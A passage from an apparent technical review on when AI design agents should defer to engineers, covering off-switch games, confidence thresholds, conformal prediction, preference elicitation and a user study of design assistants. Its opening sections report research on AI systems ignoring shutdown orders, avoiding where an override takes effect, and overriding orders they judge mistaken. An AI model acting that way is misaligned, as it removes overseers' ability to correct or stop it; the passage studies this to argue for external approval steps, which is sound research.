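An agent that is certain the change is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from deferring. It sees no gain in deferring, and a loss if the engineer ever makes mistakes or takes time to reply. This is true even if the agent's certainty is unjustified. If the true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, acting yields 2 on average, which is 4 less than deferring to a faultless engineer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for humans who sometimes choose badly: an AI system has no reason to leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain.

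Programming errors can create this false certainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI system that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function and doesn't account for that chance. In half of the faulty cases, the system takes a harmful path and ignores the human's shutdown order, which loses 50 points. Since the most anyone can gain is 2 points, no human strategy has a positive expected result. Hard-coding the system to obey the order raises the expected result to 0.9. But if the system can avoid the place where the order takes effect, it does so, and the expected result is negative again. This is a reason to put a design agent's approval step in separate software, such as the system that releases drawings to the workshop, and to leave the agent no other way to release them.

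A missing goal does similar damage. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, an AI system that infers what they want can do better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes an accurate model of what people might want. Suppose an agent's model includes only weight and strength, and the engineer orders clear space around the bolts. The space makes the bracket heavier and no stronger, so no balance of the two goals justifies the order, and the agent treats it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant goals to the model instead made the system more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience while these models are imperfect.

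Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty can't be a lasting reason to defer. A capable AI system could refuse to be switched off, learn the rest of what people want by observing them, and then act on its conclusions. If it learns in a flawed way, its conclusions will be wrong and it will no longer accept correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a reply from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell says the objection works only if the system began by ruling out what people actually want. He adds that a system that ended up with goals 99.9% as good as the true ones would probably still serve people better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answers that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would end up far from human values.

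They were discussing AI systems far more powerful than an agent that designs brackets, but design agents have a small version of the same problem. An agent that has watched an engineer design fifty brackets for one shipyard may conclude that it has nothing left to learn. If the next ship has a different maintenance routine, the agent will be confident and wrong. Russell's condition, that the agent hasn't ruled out the truth, is hard to meet because briefs often leave out a goal that nobody thought to mention.

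### When the engineer is mistaken or knows less

Even a small chance that the user will reply wrongly can remove an assistant's reason to defer. Neth describes an assistant considering a hotel booking whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 if the user always replies correctly, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of replies are wrong. The assistant may be right not to defer in such a case, but Neth argues that this is reassuring only if its beliefs about the user are sensible. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people from an AI system with the wrong goal, and this protection is weaker if the system must have the right beliefs about the goal.

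The engineer and the agent may also know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI system has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

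| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI system always defers and can't say which code it has, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI system runs the older code without asking and defers only with the newer code. The human makes no mistakes here, so full deferral is worse only because the human can't see the code.

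If the AI system could report everything it had observed, the human could make every decision without loss. But Garber and colleagues also show that letting the system report only part of what it knows sometimes means it defers less under the best strategy. So an approval request should come with the evidence behind it. An engineer who sees only a rendered bracket and an "Approve" button may know more than the system about the engine room but less about the stresses on the bracket.

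Assistance games usually have only one human, but a bracket involves a designer, a shipyard and a crew. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people with different goals may have a reason to misrepresent those goals. For example, a crew that wants easy access might exaggerate how often it services the bolts. With several people involved, the agent has to identify whose decision it is before it can defer.

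### Confidence thresholds and learned rules

A simple practical rule is to defer whenever the agent's confidence in its own choice falls below a threshold. C. K. Chow analysed a rule of this kind for pattern recognition in 1970. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold from costs. Let b be the probability that the agent's choice is right, q the probability that whoever takes over would be right, L the loss from a wrong result and γ the cost of handing over. The agent should hand over when

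b < q − γ/L

In the bracket example, asking took half an hour and a mistake took 10 hours to fix. If the engineer is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.5/10 = 0.90.

The rule is only as good as b. An agent is calibrated if it is right in, say, 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration isn't enough, because an agent that solves 62% of its tasks and reports 62% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which tasks to hand over.

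An agent that uses a single threshold also treats the engineer as equally reliable on every kind of decision. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time about wrench access and 70% about stress concentrations, while the engineer is right 95% of the time about access and 60% about stresses judged by eye. With a threshold of 75%, the agent asks the engineer about stresses and decides access itself, so each decision goes to whichever of them is less accurate.

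Learning to defer can avoid this. It trains the agent's predictions and the rule for handing over decisions together, using past cases that record both the person's decision and the right answer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The trained rule compares the agent with the person on each kind of case, so it can send access questions to the engineer and leave stress questions to the agent. But training requires many past decisions with known right answers. A design team may have these for stress failures but won't have them for how much extra weight a repairable part is worth. A rule trained on one engineer's decisions may also work badly for another.

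### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past tasks with known right answers to decide which options the agent can safely rule out. It provides a guarantee even when the agent's confidence scores are poorly calibrated.

Suppose there are 99 past tasks and the aim is to keep the right option at least 90% of the time. For each task, the method computes a score by subtracting the agent's confidence in the right option from 1. It then takes the 90th smallest score, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.8, then in a new task the agent keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If it gives 0.55 to a bracket with clear space, 0.35 to one without and 0.10 to a different mounting, it keeps the first two and asks the human. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only the first and goes ahead.

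Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied this to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposed several next steps and rated them, and the robot asked a person whenever more than one remained. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might ask which bowl if it saw a metal one and a plastic one. In simulation and on real robots, the method reached the chosen success rates and generally needed less help than simpler rules. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac, had the language model consult explanations of earlier good decisions before rating the options. Combined with conformal prediction, this reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the guarantee. The language models in these experiments are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, since a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks more often.

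The guarantee has limits that matter for design work. It is an average over tasks that resemble the past ones, so an agent calibrated on ship brackets has no guarantee on aircraft brackets. Even among ship brackets, the agent could be right nearly always on routine parts and much less often on unusual ones. The basic method also ignores stakes, since a wrong corner radius and a missing clearance each count as one error. It can only choose among the listed options. The robot system added "an option not listed here", which helps only if the model gives that option enough weight when the right one is missing.

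### Handing over partway through

These rules apply to a finished choice, but an agent may get into difficulty halfway through a long task. In August 2026, Shaikh proposed Bayesian self-escalation, in which an AI model keeps estimating how likely it is to succeed and hands the task to a stronger model, not a person, as soon as the estimate falls too low.

In a test on 257 short programming tasks, a small model solved 62% and a larger one 81%. With the method, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 75%. Together they generated about as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) as the small model did alone. When the small model instead finished every attempt before deciding whether to hand over the task, the pair had the same success rate but generated 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The comparison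 counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model's tokens cost more. It also covers only one pair of models, and the larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong.

Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the average loss from bad handover decisions is at most L times the average error in the model's estimate of its own success, so the guarantee is weak when the model is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh disguised up to 30% of the failing cases as successes. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the model handed over less often even though it needed more help. Handing over to an engineer would raise further problems, because an engineer has to read and understand half-finished work and can't take over at just any moment.

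### Steps that nobody can undo

An agent that mistakenly hollows out a corner of a CAD model can restore it in seconds, but the mistake is permanent once the shipyard has cut the metal. The threshold formula captures part of this difference. With the same engineer and a half-hour review, an agent should defer below 45% confidence if a mistake takes 1 hour to fix, below 90% if it takes 10 hours, and below 94.5% if it takes 100.

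The formula still understates the case for deferral because it gives the engineer's two possible mistakes equal weight. An engineer who wrongly rejects an irreversible step can usually approve it later, but can't undo a wrong approval. Suppose that in the off-switch example, a good change that is wrongly rejected goes ahead later and is worth 9 instead of 10. Deferring then yields 6 − 4.6e, which is better than acting if the engineer is wrong less than 87% of the time, compared with 40% before. This advantage disappears if waiting means losing the opportunity, as when a supplier's offer expires.

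Neth argues that a single failure of deferral can be catastrophic if nobody can reverse it, even if such failures are rare.

Confidence estimates are also hardest to check for the highest-stakes decisions, because those decisions are usually rare. Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 decisions in a row without a mistake, and few teams order expensive tooling that often. For such steps, a fixed list of actions that always require approval is safer than a threshold based on the agent's own estimate. The list could include releasing drawings for manufacture or deleting the only copy of a file.

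## Theory: how to present tradeoffs and learn preferences from choices

An agent that leaves a decision to the engineer still has to choose which designs to show. Suppose it has produced four brackets, all strong enough to hold the engine:

| Bracket | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | $100 |
| B | 2 kg | $70 |
| C | 3 kg | $20 |
| D | 3 kg | $80 |

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is lighter and cheaper. C dominates D too, since it weighs the same and costs less. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which any gain on one goal means a loss on another. If only weight and cost matter, the agent can drop D, but it can't choose among the other three without knowing how much the engineer would pay to save a kilogram.

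The simplest way to express that is a price. If saving a kilogram is worth v dollars, the agent should pick the bracket with the lowest cost + v × weight. A scores 100 + v and C scores 20 + 3v, so A wins when v is above 40. An engineer who chooses A over C therefore values saving a kilogram at more than $40.

No value of v selects B, because B beats A only if v is below 30 and beats C only if v is above 50. A point halfway between A and C would weigh 2 kg and cost $60, which is $10 less than B. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for such designs, which lie on the frontier but never win under a weighted sum.

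B can still be a sensible choice. Perhaps a fitter has to hold the bracket overhead with one hand, which is easy at 2 kg and tiring at 3. The first kilogram saved might then be worth $60 and the second only $10, so going from C to B is worth the extra $50, but going from B to A isn't worth another $30. If an engineer picks B for this reason, the linear model is wrong, and adjusting its weights won't fix it.

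The agent can reach B by giving the solver a limit instead of a price, for example by requesting the cheapest bracket of 2 kg or less. It can also use a curved value function. For some of Ceyhan's simulated users, dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the best value on each goal, here 1 kg and $20. If one dollar over counts 1 and one kilogram over counts k, A has a penalty of 80² = 6,400, B has k + 2,500 and C has 4k. B then has the lowest penalty for any k between about 833 and 3,900.

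It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) had experts rank their favourite options in four selection tasks, then generated 10,000 random linear weightings for each task. For one set of flights, 34% of the weightings put an option from the expert's list first. For university exam timetables, only 0.15% did, no better than picking a timetable at random. But the random weights could be negative, so most weightings rewarded something the expert disliked, such as exam clashes. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that no linear weighting would have worked.

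A headphone-shopping task gave a clearer result. When Jovine and colleagues removed the hard requirements, such as a strict budget, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4%. Engineering briefs contain many hard limits, so an agent should represent them as limits, not as large weights.

### Stating weights in advance

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, has the engineer describe their preferences before the search begins. In its simplest form, the utility of a design is

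U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ

Each u converts performance on one goal to a common scale, usually from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight on that goal. The conversions can be curved, so the theory can represent an engineer's preference for B. A system has trouble representing that preference if it makes every conversion a straight line and asks only for the weights.

Weights are also easy to misread. Suppose the engineer tells the agent that weight and cost matter equally, and the agent scales each goal from its worst value to its best. The brackets span 2 kg and $80, so equal weights make a kilogram worth $40, and A and C tie. If the agent then adds a second version of A that costs $180, nobody would buy it, because A dominates it. But the cost range is now $160, so a kilogram becomes worth $80 and A beats C by $80, even though the engineer's statement hasn't changed. An agent can avoid this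 by confirming the exchange rate ("Would you pay $40 to save a kilogram?") rather than the weights.

Agents can already follow a tradeoff that someone has spelled out. In *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026), a language-model agent for chip design was allowed to give up timing margin of up to 5% of the clock period to reduce power or area. It stayed within the limit on all five chips, but power hardly fell on some of them.

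The engineer doesn't always need to give an exact weight. *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) treats the weights as random and calculates how likely each design is to be best. Suppose the agent's estimate of v follows a bell curve with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. A is best whenever v is above $40, which has a probability of 84%. If the standard deviation is $30, the probability falls to 63%, and the agent should probably ask more. If the mean is $70 and the standard deviation is $10, A is best with a probability of 99.9%, so the agent has no reason to ask, even though it still doesn't know v to within $10.

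Liu and colleagues developed the method for ground vehicles, where a longer frame puts more wheel or track on the ground but widens the turning circle. They show that small changes in the weights can make the best design jump from one extreme to another when tradeoffs are linear, but that it shifts gradually when they are curved. The method needs the right kind of utility function, since a linear one gives B a probability of zero whatever the distribution of v.

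### Learning from choices between pairs

Instead of asking for weights, an agent can show two designs and ask which one the engineer prefers. People make mistakes and change their minds, so the agent needs a model of how choices relate to preferences. The standard one comes from Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani in 2005. If g is the utility of a design, the probability that the engineer picks A over C is

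Pr(A over C) = Φ((g(A) − g(C)) / (√2 λ))

Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, rises from 0 to 1, and λ measures how noisy the choices are. A larger gap makes the choice more reliable, as in the off-switch game's model of human error.

After each choice, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each possible preference by the probability that an engineer with that preference would have made the choice. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose v is equally likely to be $20 or $60, and √2 λ is $40. The utility gap between A and C is 2v − 80, which is −$40 if v is $20 and +$40 if v is $60. The engineer would pick A 16% of the time with the lower v and 84% of the time with the higher v. So if the engineer picks A, the probability that v is $60 rises from 50% to 84%. A second, equally informative choice that also favors the higher v would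 raise it to 97%.

To decide which pair to show next, the agent can choose the one whose better member has the highest expected utility:

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}]

EUBO stands for "expected utility of the best option". *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses questions about pairs in Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses the next design to test using a statistical model of the results so far. The system alternates between asking about pairs and testing new designs.

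For the brackets, it's easier to work with the total cost + v × weight, where lower is better. If v is $20, C is best with a total of $80. If v is $60, A is best with $160. The better of A and C therefore averages $120. Pairing B with either A or C gives an average of $135, and every pair that includes D gives at least $140, so the agent should ask about A and C. The best average total without asking is $140, so the value of information is $20 for a perfectly reliable answer and about $14 with the noise in the example.

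Under a linear model, B never wins, so the pair of A and C always scores at least as well as any pair with B in it. An agent using that model can keep learning about v without ever showing the engineer B, the bracket that would reveal its mistake. It should therefore occasionally include a comparison that its model rates as useless. Even if the engineer then chooses B over both A and C, that doesn't prove the linear model wrong, because with this much noise the probability of two such slips can be as high as 16%.

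Many systems avoid assuming that utility is linear by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each design's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. The model assumes that similar designs have similar utilities. It is more flexible than a linear model, but the agent needs more comparisons to fit it.

Language models may reduce that number. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asks the person questions in plain language. A language model reads the answers and predicts which design the person would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs per round. The system fits a Gaussian process to these predictions and uses it to choose the next designs to test. A remark such as "anything above 2 kg is out" settles many pairs at once.

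Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on ten problems, including one that involves choosing the thickness of car body parts for a side-impact crash while balancing 11 outcomes. With one message per round, the system could match or beat methods that received 8 to 16 exact comparisons. The advantage was greatest in the first rounds and shrank as the other methods gathered data. Asking the language model to compare pairs of designs worked better than asking it to score each one.

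These tests used simulated users, each with a written description of its utility function. The result therefore shows that a language model can turn clearly stated preferences into useful data, but not that engineers can state their preferences that clearly.

### Steering from one design to the next

Interactive multi-objective optimisation lets the engineer react to actual designs instead of describing preferences in the abstract. The system shows a design, the engineer asks for a change, and the system computes another.

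In the reference-point method, the engineer names a target, such as 1.5 kg and $60, and the system looks for the design whose largest shortfall is smallest. With each goal scaled by its range, B misses the target by at most 0.25, A by 0.5 and C by 0.75, so the system shows the engineer B. In the NIMBUS method, the engineer instead says whether each goal should improve, improve up to a level, stay the same, get worse within a limit, or change freely. An engineer looking at C could ask for less weight and let the cost rise to $75, which also leads to B.

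ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, replaces these forms with conversation. A language model translates requests such as "something between the last two" into weights, limits or targets, and a conventional solver does the computing. Ceyhan compared it with both older methods on standard test problems, using a simulated user that had a hidden value function and could judge a design only by looking at it.

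ParetoChat's users looked at five to seven designs on average, compared with roughly nine to 25 for the other methods. With a linear value function and two goals, their final choices were no worse. With curved value functions, ParetoChat did worse than both older methods on every type of problem. With three goals, for instance, the final choice fell short of the best design by 3.3% of the range between best and worst, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method. Some of the gap comes from the shorter search. In a three-goal test with a linear value function, looking at about 11 designs instead of six raised the number of runs that found the best design from 1 to 9 out of 30.

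Ceyhan also used the system on real delivery data and reports a translation error. The user asked for the shortest possible delivery delay, then asked twice more whether it could go lower. Each time, ParetoChat used a weighted sum that still included the other goals. It put delivery delay strictly first only when the user named the method that does this. The error did little harm, because the last weighted sum had already reached the same delay of 285 minutes, but the user could recognise it only because ParetoChat displayed the weights. The company's solver also accepted only weights and priority orders, so no phrasing of the request could have produced a compromise like B.

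*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that people steer by moving two kinds of limit. A hard bound is one a design must not cross, and a soft bound is a target. The system treats both as rough statements that the person may revise. It also checks whether relaxing a bound slightly would bring a large gain elsewhere. For example, if the engineer sets a limit of 1.9 kg, only A qualifies. The engineer would probably want to know that allowing another 100 grams would admit B and save $30.

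In one study, 21 online workers chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. They rated the bounds as more expressive than comparing pairs (4.25 against 3.20 out of 5) but also as more mental effort (3.75 against 2.75). The check for overlooked options made them stop sooner after a good image appeared, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. Participants aimed for an assigned balance, so the study tested how well they could communicate a preference, not how they formed one.

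The largest difference came from planning radiotherapy for three past cancer patients, with six goals and a 30-minute limit. On a scale where the clinically approved plans score 1, an expert's plans averaged 1.11 with the bounds and 0.80 with pairwise choices. This case study is promising, but it involved only one expert and three patients. It makes sense that a clinician who knows the safe dose for a bladder would rather enter it than reveal it through a series of choices.

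Letting designers steer an optimiser can make its search less thorough. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 18 people with experience in interface design adjusted web pages to balance two goals, such as speed and accuracy, using simulated test results. In one version, Bayesian optimisation proposed eight candidates and a language model picked the one that best fitted the designer's request. Participants felt more in control than when the optimiser worked alone, and 12 of the 18 liked this version best. But the optimiser alone found significantly better frontiers, and the version with requests wasn't significantly better than adjusting the page by hand. However, the comparison measured coverage of the whole frontier, which doesn't matter to a designer who already knows which part they care about.

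### Browsing many designs

Some engineers would rather see the options before forming a preference. In "design by shopping", the computer generates a large set of designs, and the engineer explores them with plots and filters. This suits someone who doesn't yet know how much saving a kilogram is worth, because the plots show what they would have to give up to save it.

Browsing works well for three brackets, but the exam timetabling task had 4,938 timetables on its frontier. Jovine and colleagues tried having a language model do the browsing, guided by a paragraph in which an expert described the priorities. In one method, the model turned the paragraph into weights, checked the winning option and revised the weights. In the other, it ran a tournament, picking one option from each of 24 random batches of 32 and then a winner from those 24. Both methods generally matched or beat simple scoring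 rules and asking the model to rank everything at once. The weights worked best where the expert's preferences were close to linear, while the tournament was more reliable across tasks.

A tournament of that size still misses most of the frontier, since any particular timetable had about a one-in-seven chance of being in one of the batches. The written priorities also left much undecided. When four other people read them and made their own selections, many of their first choices weren't on the expert's list.

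A language model is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making the final choice. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared language models with people on the same images in interface design studies and found that the models systematically failed to reproduce people's preferences.

### When the question shapes the answer

People often form their preferences on the spot, so the way a question is asked can change the answer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people set a minimum selling price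 for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one.

This effect mostly persisted when economists tried to eliminate it by using real money, clearer instructions and economists to run the sessions. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on amounts of money when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Two teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An engineer who chooses one bracket per ship and hears about the result years later works under none of these conditions.

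By the same reasoning, asking how many dollars a kilogram is worth may make the engineer think more about cost than a choice between A and C would. Suppose the engineer says $25 but then chooses A, which implies a value of more than $40. An agent that averages the two answers hides a disagreement the engineer could resolve. It would do better to point out that $25 a kilogram leads to C and let the engineer decide which answer to change.

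The set of options an agent shows also affects which one people choose. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an option that is dominated by one alternative but not the other makes people more likely to choose the dominating alternative. If B dominates D but A doesn't, showing D alongside A and B may make B more appealing.

Tests with simulated users rarely capture this. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) evaluates optimisation agents through whole conversations. Its simulated decision-makers, much like Ceyhan's, don't know their preferences at first and discover them by seeing solutions. But their utility functions are fixed from the start, so the agent's wording can't change them. Ceyhan cites older work with real people by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who found that decision-makers return to options they have rejected, often stop after a few rounds,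 and may choose differently depending on where they started. An agent could test whether the starting point matters by running a second search from the opposite end of the frontier and checking whether the engineer arrives at the same design.

### Many goals, missing designs and several people

Frontiers grow quickly as goals are added. Among 1,000 random designs with unrelated scores on each goal, about 7 are on the frontier with two goals, 29 with three, 76 with four and 157 with five. The frontier is larger still when goals conflict. The engineer also has more outcomes to compare. Plotting every pair of the 11 outcomes in the car crash problem would take 55 plots. An agent can reduce the number of comparisons by turning some goals into limits and leaving out goals whose scores barely differ among the remaining designs. Both steps remove information, so the agent should tell the engineer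 when it takes them.

The frontier also contains only the designs that someone generated. If the agent had found a bracket that weighs 2 kg and costs $50, it would dominate B, and an ordinary weighted sum would select it for any v between 30 and 50. Even careful questions about A, B and C would not reveal that this bracket exists.

A missing goal can be worse, because it makes the agent discard good designs. B dominates D on weight and cost, but if D is the only bracket the shipyard can repair, D belongs on the frontier. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat takes the list of goals as given and doesn't look for hidden ones.

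Finally, the people involved may disagree. Suppose the purchasing manager values a kilogram at $20 and the naval architect values it at $60, so the manager wants C and the architect wants A. At their average of $40, A and C tie and B comes last. But if the agent picks A or C, the person who wanted the other loses $40 compared with their first choice, whereas with B each loses only $30. B is therefore the worst choice if the agent averages their values and the best if it minimizes the largest loss to either person. Both rules are reasonable, so the people involved should choose between them rather than leave that to the agent.

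An agent that pools answers from two people who firmly disagree won't detect the disagreement, because their combined answers look like those of one person who keeps changing their mind. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) proposes modelling several distinct types of preference instead of a single utility function. This could reveal the two camps, but it can't determine which should prevail.

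### What a fair presentation shows

For the four brackets, the agent could present the frontier like this:

| Bracket | What it gives up | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 kg, $100 | $30 compared with B, $80 compared with C | Going from 2 kg to 1 kg is worth more than $30, and going from 3 kg to 1 kg more than $80 |
| B: 2 kg, $70 | 1 kg compared with A, $50 compared with C | Going from 3 kg to 2 kg is worth more than $50, but going on to 1 kg less than $30 |
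| C: 3 kg, $20 | 1 kg compared with B, 2 kg compared with A | Going to 2 kg is worth less than $50, and going to 1 kg less than $80 |

The last column doesn't depend on every kilogram being worth the same, so an engineer who prefers B can see why that choice is reasonable.

The numbers should also have a margin of error. The weights come from the CAD model and are probably accurate, but the costs may be estimates. If B turns out to cost $55 instead of $70, it becomes the best choice for someone who values every kilogram at $40. In that case, a supplier's quote would help more than another question about preferences.

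Errors in the engineering model can matter even more. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) compared two models of the same line-following robot, one that an expert wrote and one that engineers built with a language model's help. Under the second model, designs from its own frontier dominated 22 of 29 designs from the expert model's frontier. Neither model was the ground truth. An agent should therefore tell the engineer which assumption the ranking depends on most, such as a material price, a load or a stress formula.

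Below the table, the agent should explain in one line that it left out D because B and C beat it on weight and cost. This gives an engineer who knows about the shipyard's repair equipment a chance to object.

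## Experiments with engineers, designers and clients

The theory so far treats the engineer mainly as a source of answers. Experiments with people can also show how a question affects the person who hears it. The most detailed experiment is the study that the engine bracket comes from.

### Four kinds of help with one bracket

Gmeiner and colleagues took the bracket task from a study they published in 2023, in which mechanical designers new to generative design often failed to produce a usable bracket, although they knew CAD and were familiar with this kind of part. Many got the loads wrong or left too little clear space around the bolts. Help menus, forums and video tutorials didn't seem to solve the problem, so in the new study the researchers tried assistants that prompt designers to think.

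The 20 participants had mechanical engineering backgrounds, and most were students. All had used Fusion 360 for at least two years but had never tried its generative design feature. Fifteen worked with a voice assistant that they believed was an AI system but that a person operated remotely. The operator watched their screen, listened to them think aloud, and typed messages for a synthetic voice to read out. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers try out an assistant before building it.

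Each kind of help went to five designers. The first assistant only asked questions, and it answered designers' questions with more questions. The second offered a planning document and a board for sketching the forces on the bracket, made suggestions, and answered questions. The study's first author operated both assistants. For the third group, generative design experts from Autodesk, the maker of Fusion 360, helped however they liked, as long as they didn't tell the designer what to do. The last five designers had no assistant.

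A bracket could earn five points, one each for passing a stress simulation, having a correct load setup, having a sensible weight, leaving enough room around the fasteners, and staying within the size limits. Each designer submitted three of the solver's shapes, and only the best one counted.

| Help | Scores out of 5 | Mean score | Passed the stress simulation | Mean working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
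| Questions only | 2, 5, 3, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 4 of 5 | 56 minutes |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 3.2 | 3 of 5 | 82 minutes |
| Autodesk experts | 5, 3, 1, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 4 of 5 | 43 minutes |
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 of 5 | 59 minutes |

The difference between some help and none is large, even for groups this small. All five unsupported designers set up the loads incorrectly, and only one of the 15 supported designers scored as low as they did. The ranking of the three assistants is much less certain. If the two designers who scored 2 with the planning assistant had scored 4, its mean would have matched the mean for the questions.

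The cause of the improvement is less clear. The operator of the first two assistants knew the usual mistakes from the 2023 study, including missing bolt clearances. The planning document even included an instruction to consider access for maintenance and installation, a hint the unsupported group didn't get. So the experiment shows that well-timed help from someone who knows the likely mistakes leads to better brackets. It doesn't show that a question works better than a plain reminder, or that an AI system could ask the right question without knowing the mistakes in advance. A fifth group with a printed list of common mistakes would have helped separate these explanations.

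The participants were also first-time users of the tool, and experienced users may make different mistakes. Everyone knew that nobody would build the bracket. Most of the working professionals were in the group that the Autodesk experts helped, which could have raised that group's scores.

### When questions and corrections worked

Across the individual sessions, the question-only assistant asked 118 questions. After 30 of them, about a quarter, the designer visibly considered something new. One designer similarly estimated that about 25% of the questions helped and said the rest were a distraction. Some designers found questions redundant but preferred that to missing an important step.

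The planning assistant sent 196 messages. About half helped designers with the task or the software, but only 16 (8%, which the paper misreports as 0.06%) led them to consider something new. The number of new considerations did not reliably predict the score. One designer had none and scored 4, while another had eight and scored 2.

Several of the most useful questions made designers picture the bracket in use. The designer who went back to make room for a socket had just heard a question about assembly and servicing. In the interview afterwards, they said the question was "basically telling me that I needed to leave some clearance". They still preferred it to an instruction, because not every part is serviced the same way and they were free to ignore a question.

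Another designer had set up the loads back to front, so the solver produced an unstable bracket. The assistant asked which side held the engine's weight, and the designer corrected the setup. A third had weak shapes but didn't know what was wrong with them. When the assistant asked why the solver might have generated them, the designer checked the forces and found the error. The assistant also helped a designer who had made no major mistakes by asking about the engine's environment, which reminded the designer that a ship's bracket has to withstand sideways loads too.

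But the assistant later asked the designer who had corrected the reversed loads, "What would happen if the load cases were set up incorrectly?" By then the setup was right. The question made the designer doubt it and change it, and the final setup was wrong. Gmeiner and colleagues suggest that repeated questions led some designers to think the assistant knew something they didn't.

A different designer had applied a force to a surface and also fixed that surface in place, so the force had no effect on the rest of the bracket. When the assistant asked what the designer intended, the designer gave an explanation based on the same misunderstanding, became more convinced by it, and did not correct the error.

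Telling people directly didn't always work either. The planning assistant repeatedly pointed out load errors to two designers and suggested fixes, but both followed their own intuition. One later praised the assistant for explaining that the loads cancelled out, calling it "good feedback to modify the constraints". That designer's final bracket still had the wrong loads and failed the stress simulation, so a designer's praise for an assistant is weak evidence that the design improved.

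A correction did work for one designer, who had sketched the forces correctly but then entered them wrongly in Fusion 360. The assistant pointed out that the setup didn't match the sketch, and the designer fixed it and scored 5. This is a single case, but designers may find it easier to accept a correction based on their own earlier work than one that depends on the assistant's authority.

Another option is to let designers see the consequences of an error. One designer, after a reminder to run a preview, discovered that the bolts had too little clear space. Some of the Autodesk experts also recommended an early preview. When one of them saw heavy, blocky shapes, he or she sent the designer back to check the loads. If a designer had already moved on to another step, some experts held a comment back until a better moment.

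### What speech adds to a CAD file

The operators could hear the designers as well as see their screens. A CAD file contains the shapes and the sequence of commands that produced them. It can show that someone rounded an edge, but not whether they did it for appearance, strength or easier manufacturing. *Lost in Translation* (Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a designer's spoken thoughts add.

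Ten designers worked in Fusion for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. Five started their own projects from scratch, and five continued a model that someone else had begun. Ten CAD experts then reviewed two recordings each, one with the designer's voice and one without, so that every recording was reviewed once each way. The experts made 483 comments. About two weeks after the modelling sessions, the designers judged whether each comment was relevant and helpful.

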